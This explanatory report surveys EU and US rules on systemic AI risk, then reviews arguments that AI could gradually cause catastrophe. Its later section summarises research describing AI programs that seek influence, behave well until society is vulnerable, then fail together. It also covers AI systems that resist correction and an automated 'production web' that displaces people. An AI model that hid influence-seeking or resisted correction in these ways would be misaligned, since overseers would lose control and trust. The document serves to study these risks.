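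The duty to assess new functions before launch has had some effect. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

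The Commission has also challenged the content of assessments. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of data on its own marketplace, where the Commission's test shoppers had found unsafe baby toys and small electronics. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's assessment of addictive design had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night. Companies can contest preliminary findings, but these two show that a regulator can ask for particular measurements.

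### The AI Act and the most capable models

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

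The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵calculations. That would take about a month on 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

This definition excludes most of the systems that caused harm in earlier cases. The fund's selling program in 2010, Facebook's points system and PredPol were not general-purpose models. The developer of a language model could still argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. For example, simple Q-learning programs can also keep prices high.

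Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives them one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow an approved code or standard must show that its own methods are adequate.

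Under the code, a developer identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on this before it puts the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

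- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Slow economic or social feedback loops are not on this list, although a chatbot that flatters people into false beliefs might count as harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to societal well-being and democratic processes. A feedback loop could therefore fall within the code, but only if the developer identifies it as a risk.

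Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. A gradual change, such as political parties becoming a little nastier every month, may never produce an incident to report.

### Duties in force in December 2026

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed part of the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay applies only to the chapter on "high-risk" uses of AI.

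| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DSA assessments, safeguards and audits | In force |
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | In force for new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Most AI Act transparency duties | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as in hiring, public services and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

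The postponed chapter contains the Act's most direct rule on feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This rule would cover a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check if the city kept retraining it on the city's own investigations.

### A shopping agent with 50 million users

Suppose a company releases a shopping agent to 50 million people in the EU, who each tell it to "get me the best deal". That exceeds the threshold of 45 million users, but the duties to assess systemic harm still depend on where the agent runs and who made its model.

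| Situation | Duty to assess systemic risk before launch | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is part of a marketplace already under the DSA's strictest duties | Yes, if a critical impact is likely | The marketplace |
| It is a separate app that counts as a platform or search engine | No, the duty starts four months after the Commission designates the service | The app's maker, later |
| It is a separate app that counts as neither | None under the DSA | Nobody |
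| Its model has systemic risk under the AI Act | Yes, but for the model and not the agent | The model's developer |

The law is clearest for the marketplace. The preamble to the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, makes the DSA's assessment, safeguards and audit the "first point of entry" for checking AI inside a very large platform. The Commission took up such a case in January 2026, when it began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of the chatbot Grok's functions before adding them.

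A separate app might fall outside the DSA, because the law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and an agent that shops privately for one person may not do that. If the app did qualify, it could still run for about ten months before its first assessment was due, even if it gained all its users on the first day. Companies report their user numbers as a six-month average, and the strictest duties begin four months after designation.

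The model's developer would test the model for the four listed risks, but might know nothing about the agent's instructions or how many people used it. Article 55 would not apply to the app's maker if it had bought the model from that developer. Shopping is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Even a conscientious company could miss the main danger if it relies on a small pilot. Suppose a shop has 10,000 heaters and cuts the price, and one user in a thousand wants one. A pilot with 1% of users would produce 500 orders, and every buyer would get a heater. After the full release, 50,000 orders would arrive at once. The shop would sell out, and 40,000 agents would move on to other sellers, whose pricing software would probably raise prices.

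Sellers would then adapt. Some might advertise a few heaters at a very low price to attract agents, then offer them something more expensive. The pilot would not reveal this, because 500 orders are too few to change how anyone sells. To find the problem, the company would have to simulate many copies of its agent alongside sellers who learn, a test that neither law specifies.

### Preparing for rare, large harms

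In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that regulators pay too little attention to unlikely but enormous harms from AI. Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for events that are hard to predict, have extreme effects and seem easy to explain afterwards. Kolt doubts that markets will deal with such risks, because AI companies do not pay for harm spread across society.

Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €50 billion of damage. The expected loss to society is €50 million a year. If the company that makes the agent is worth €500 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most €500,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for €5 million a year would be well worth the money for society, but the company would lose money by buying it.

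Kolt proposes five principles for regulators: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. For the shopping agent, anticipation could mean simulating a rush of orders before launch, and experimentation could mean trying different limits on the agents' combined buying. Regulators could diversify by using audits, liability and emergency powers together, in case one fails. Scalable rules would become stricter as the agent gained users, without a ten-month wait. To recalibrate risk, regulators could give the one-in-1,000 disaster its full weight when comparing costs and benefits.

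These principles are sensible but too general to help a regulator choose which of the many imaginable disasters to prepare for, and a black swan may not be among them. Measures that work whatever the cause, such as a way to pause all the agents quickly, may therefore be more useful than detailed forecasts. When Kolt wrote, the AI Act was still a proposal that mainly addressed immediate risks. The final Act goes further, but only for the most capable models.

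### Three bills in the US Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models), none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

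| Proposal | Who tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and liability for unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately. A White House task force is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

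Liability for unintended actions would suit cases like the Medicare breach, where one agent harmed one organisation. It would be less help to a seller who slowly loses customers because thousands of agents prefer quick replies, since the seller could not point to any one action that caused the loss. Evaluators inside a company would also miss this kind of harm if they tested one copy of a model at a time.

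### Measurement, self-assessment and delay

Before release, a company can measure parts of the process that leads to systemic harm, such as how prices react in a simulated market, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. It cannot measure the harm itself in advance, because it cannot know how sellers will respond to an agent they have never dealt with. A pilot that gives the agent to everyone in one town would reveal more than one that gives it to 1% of people everywhere, because local shops would face the full demand and start to adapt. It would still miss some effects, since national online sellers would see only a small increase in orders.

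Another objection is that companies are judging themselves. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and called for mandatory independent audits. Companies do have an incentive to find little wrong, but they also have the data and know their systems best. It therefore makes sense for them to do the first assessment if somebody else can check it. The Commission's test shoppers were a good check in the Temu case because they produced evidence that Temu did not control.

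Finally, assessments can delay useful products. PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, a trade-press explainer, says the DSA's pre-launch rule "turns a product launch into a regulatory event". If the shopping agent would save each of its 50 million users €1 a month, a month's delay costs them €50 million. The delay is worth it if the assessment removes, say, a 5% chance of a loss greater than €1 billion, but not if it only produces paperwork. The DSA limits this cost by requiring assessment before launch only when a critical impact is likely, and a company could reduce it further by releasing the agent in stages while testing continues.

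## Could such effects add up to a catastrophe?

Most of the harms described so far were limited or reversible. Share prices recovered within minutes in 2010, OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot within days, and Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model. But several researchers argue that such harms could combine as AI takes over more work, until people permanently lose control of their economies and governments. They call this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

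### The argument step by step

No single author gives the whole argument in this form, but together they make roughly this case:

1. People keep markets, governments and culture roughly in line with their interests by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because these institutions need their work.
2. AI is especially good at pursuing measurable goals, so organisations that hand decisions to it pursue their proxy measures harder.
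3. A firm or country that holds back loses ground to its rivals, so few hold back.
4. Damage begins to grow faster than people can correct it.
5. Several institutions go wrong together, so none can repair the others.
6. People lose their leverage because nobody needs their work.
7. The loss of control therefore becomes permanent, and could end in extinction.

The concern about measurable goals comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *What failure looks like* (2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A machine can learn to persuade by trying many messages and counting votes, but it has no comparable way to measure whether Bob chose well. Similarly, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

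At first people would notice such problems and improve the proxies. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to fix without AI, and the AI they used would also be pursuing something easy to measure. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons why people couldn't reverse this later. Anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, people who profit lobby against change, and rising figures make it unclear whether anything is wrong. Society also comes to depend on the systems, and the systems may resist correction. Clarke sees a precedent in the British colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori chiefs needed guns to keep up with one another, and trade with the British at first made Māori better off,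 but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

The other half of Christiano's essay describes a more sudden disaster. Training favours programs that score well, and a program that seeks influence may score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Such programs might behave well until a war or cyberattack left society vulnerable. Failures would then spread from one automated system to the next, much as Perrow described in tightly coupled plants, and people could not recover.

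*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which no single program or company is to blame. Firms start using software to manage their staff, and firms without it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities and manufacturing start supplying one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from firms outside it. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that it harms consumers. By the time people realise that it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it too much to stop it. The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, because competition drives the process regardless of who takes each step.

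The production web also appears in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), *TASRA* sorts risks by whether anyone intends the harm. That distinction is useful because laws against misuse would do little about the production web, where nobody intends the harm.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse. In the paper's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

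*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose their leverage. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of total output, so the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and staffed its police and army, its government could ignore its citizens too.

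One institution may also be unable to make up for another's failure. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people who have lost their jobs. This would replace their wages, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

### Where the authors differ

| Account | Main cause | Must AI seek power? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow version | Optimising what is easy to measure | No | People can no longer steer society |
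| Christiano, sudden version | Training that produces influence-seeking programs | Yes | Automated systems fail together |
| Critch | Competition between automated firms | No | Firms use up what people need to live |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms that weaken society | No | A shock causes collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | No | People lose influence for good, and may die out |

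These differences affect what would help. Christiano describes what could happen if developers fail to make AI do what people intend, but in a comment on his essay he said he expected them to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think that would not be enough, since perfectly obedient systems could still replace the workers and soldiers whose cooperation governments need. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against harming humanity, and he also wants to reduce the pressure to compete. He is much more pessimistic than Christiano. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

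### Slow adoption and resistance

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They distinguish three stages, which Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate with software. Invention produces a language model, innovation turns it into a product such as a code editor, and diffusion happens as people change how they work.

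Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI in areas where mistakes are dangerous to lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations and regulators limit how quickly it spreads. They describe a future in which people and advanced AI divide the work, and recommend preparing for catastrophes by making society more resilient. If they are right, damage is unlikely to spread faster than institutions can correct it, because they will have time to learn from small failures.

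Adoption has so far been slow in finance, where firms still mostly keep AI agents away from autonomous trading, but chatbots have spread quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users less than two and a half years after its launch. Once people have adopted a system, a change to it can reach them almost instantly, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions time to prepare for a new product, but not for a bad update to one that people already rely on. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects more broadly that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how much superintelligent AI could change.

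People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for considering only feedback that makes matters worse and treating the public as passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Recent opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Many of the workers now threatened are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers. Institutions also differ, so Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths.

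This is a good objection to any forecast of steady worldwide decline, but it slightly overstates what the earlier authors left out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Resistance is not necessarily reassuring either. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a severe social upheaval before the technology arrives.

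In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubts that the slow version would last. He argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to make better AI and undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything else.

### Ownership and votes

A common economic reply is that people don't need jobs to have power, because they can own shares in automated firms and vote to tax them. For example, suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI triples the total to 300, but wages fall to 15 and owners receive 285. A 20% tax on the owners' income would raise 57, and giving that to workers would bring their total to 72, compared with 60 before.

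So the reply depends on whether voters could still make the government collect the tax. Owners would have far more money to spend on lobbying, and the government would depend on them for nearly all its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a good income for a long time through shares or state payments while gradually losing their say in what the economy produces. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages of ownership and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

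Neither precedent is decisive. The aristocracy lost power to other people, who could then be pressed to share it. Oil money does not always destroy democracy, as Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example suggests that countries should settle how to share the income from AI while most voters still have jobs.

Even if every automated firm faithfully obeys its shareholders, their control may not prevent harm. Shareholders receive all the profit from a polluting factory, for example, but breathe only a little of the bad air. Critch's production web could therefore do great harm while serving its owners' financial interests, unless governments could still regulate it.

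### Incentives or vague goals?

Some people would accept much of this argument but blame bad incentives rather than vague goals. By 2020 Facebook's managers knew that their points system rewarded hostility, but they still judged a proposed fix partly by its effect on engagement. A more precise definition of "meaningful" would not have made them more willing to give up engagement.

Critch largely agrees, as does Kulveit's team, since both put competition at the centre of their accounts. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a single organisation could fix the problem by choosing a better goal. The fund that sold so quickly in 2010 could have, because it had made a similar sale the year before with safer settings. A Chinese delivery platform that on its own gave couriers longer deadlines would have risked losing customers to its rivals. Better instructions are enough in the fund's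 case, but the delivery platforms also need rules that bind all of them.

### Three disputed premises

The argument depends most on the claims that damage happens faster than people can correct it, that institutions fail together, and that people lose their leverage. If any of these claims is false, people have a way to recover.

Suppose someone gives each of the three claims a 30% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 2.7%. But they probably aren't independent, since a society that can't correct one institution in time is more likely to see others fail. If the truth of the first claim raised the chance of each of the others to 60%, the chance of all three would be 10.8%. Two people could therefore give each claim the same chance and still differ by a factor of four on the chance of a catastrophe.

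Recent evidence on how quickly such harms are corrected is mixed. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model within days in 2025, but the organisations affected by the false murder tip and the Medicare breach in 2026 learned of them only after more than 80 days. China's main food delivery platforms took about six years to end the fines for lateness that journalists had exposed. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Over 80 days, a harm that doubles every 40 days grows fourfold, while one that doubles every eight days grows about a thousandfold. Neither 2026 incident grew like that, and the cases are too different to show whether correction is getting slower.

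Experiments in 2026 found that more capable language models make more similar trading decisions, so different organisations using them could make the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that a shared failure can look like agreement, because every agent confidently gives the same wrong answer. Like Hammond and colleagues, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for harms that emerge only when AI systems interact, in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. In one imagined scenario, trading agents in an electricity grid herd or keep prices high. In another, agents in a welfare system end up giving citizens something like a social score that nobody designed. These scenarios identify possible failures but don't show how likely they are.

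All these examples involve AI systems failing together, but it is harder to imagine courts, governments, unions and the press all failing together. *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter, uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example of harm from the combined decisions of many institutions, but governments and central banks still rescued the banks. Outside checks have also worked recently, as when the European Commission sent test shoppers to Temu in 2025.

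**Leverage.** In 2026, China's delivery riders and drivers won agreements with platforms that still need their labour, although state pressure helped. Amsterdam's benefit recipients had no labour to withdraw, and their council won some changes to the welfare model but could not stop it. These two cases fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument but are far too few to establish it, and nobody has yet observed a society in which most people's work is unnecessary.

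### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Experts rated severity only for risks in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

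For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective ones. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

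| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive race to develop and use AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with safeguards, every risk had at least a 5% chance. Inequality and unemployment, a risk close to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, had an 11% chance.

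These numbers are alarming, but they are not estimates of the permanent catastrophe that Christiano and the others describe. A single severe hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in damage. The risks also overlap, so adding their percentages would count some disasters several times. And a five-year horizon is too short to capture a loss of control that might take decades.

The experts may also be too pessimistic. They study AI risks for a living, some volunteered for the survey, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the estimated chance of a far worse catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. In one of those tournaments, the estimated chance of human extinction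 from AI this century was roughly 3%.

Experts in the survey judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for protecting them to AI developers, governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken all of these institutions at once, because a developer that takes precautions falls behind its rivals and so has a reason to lobby for weaker rules.
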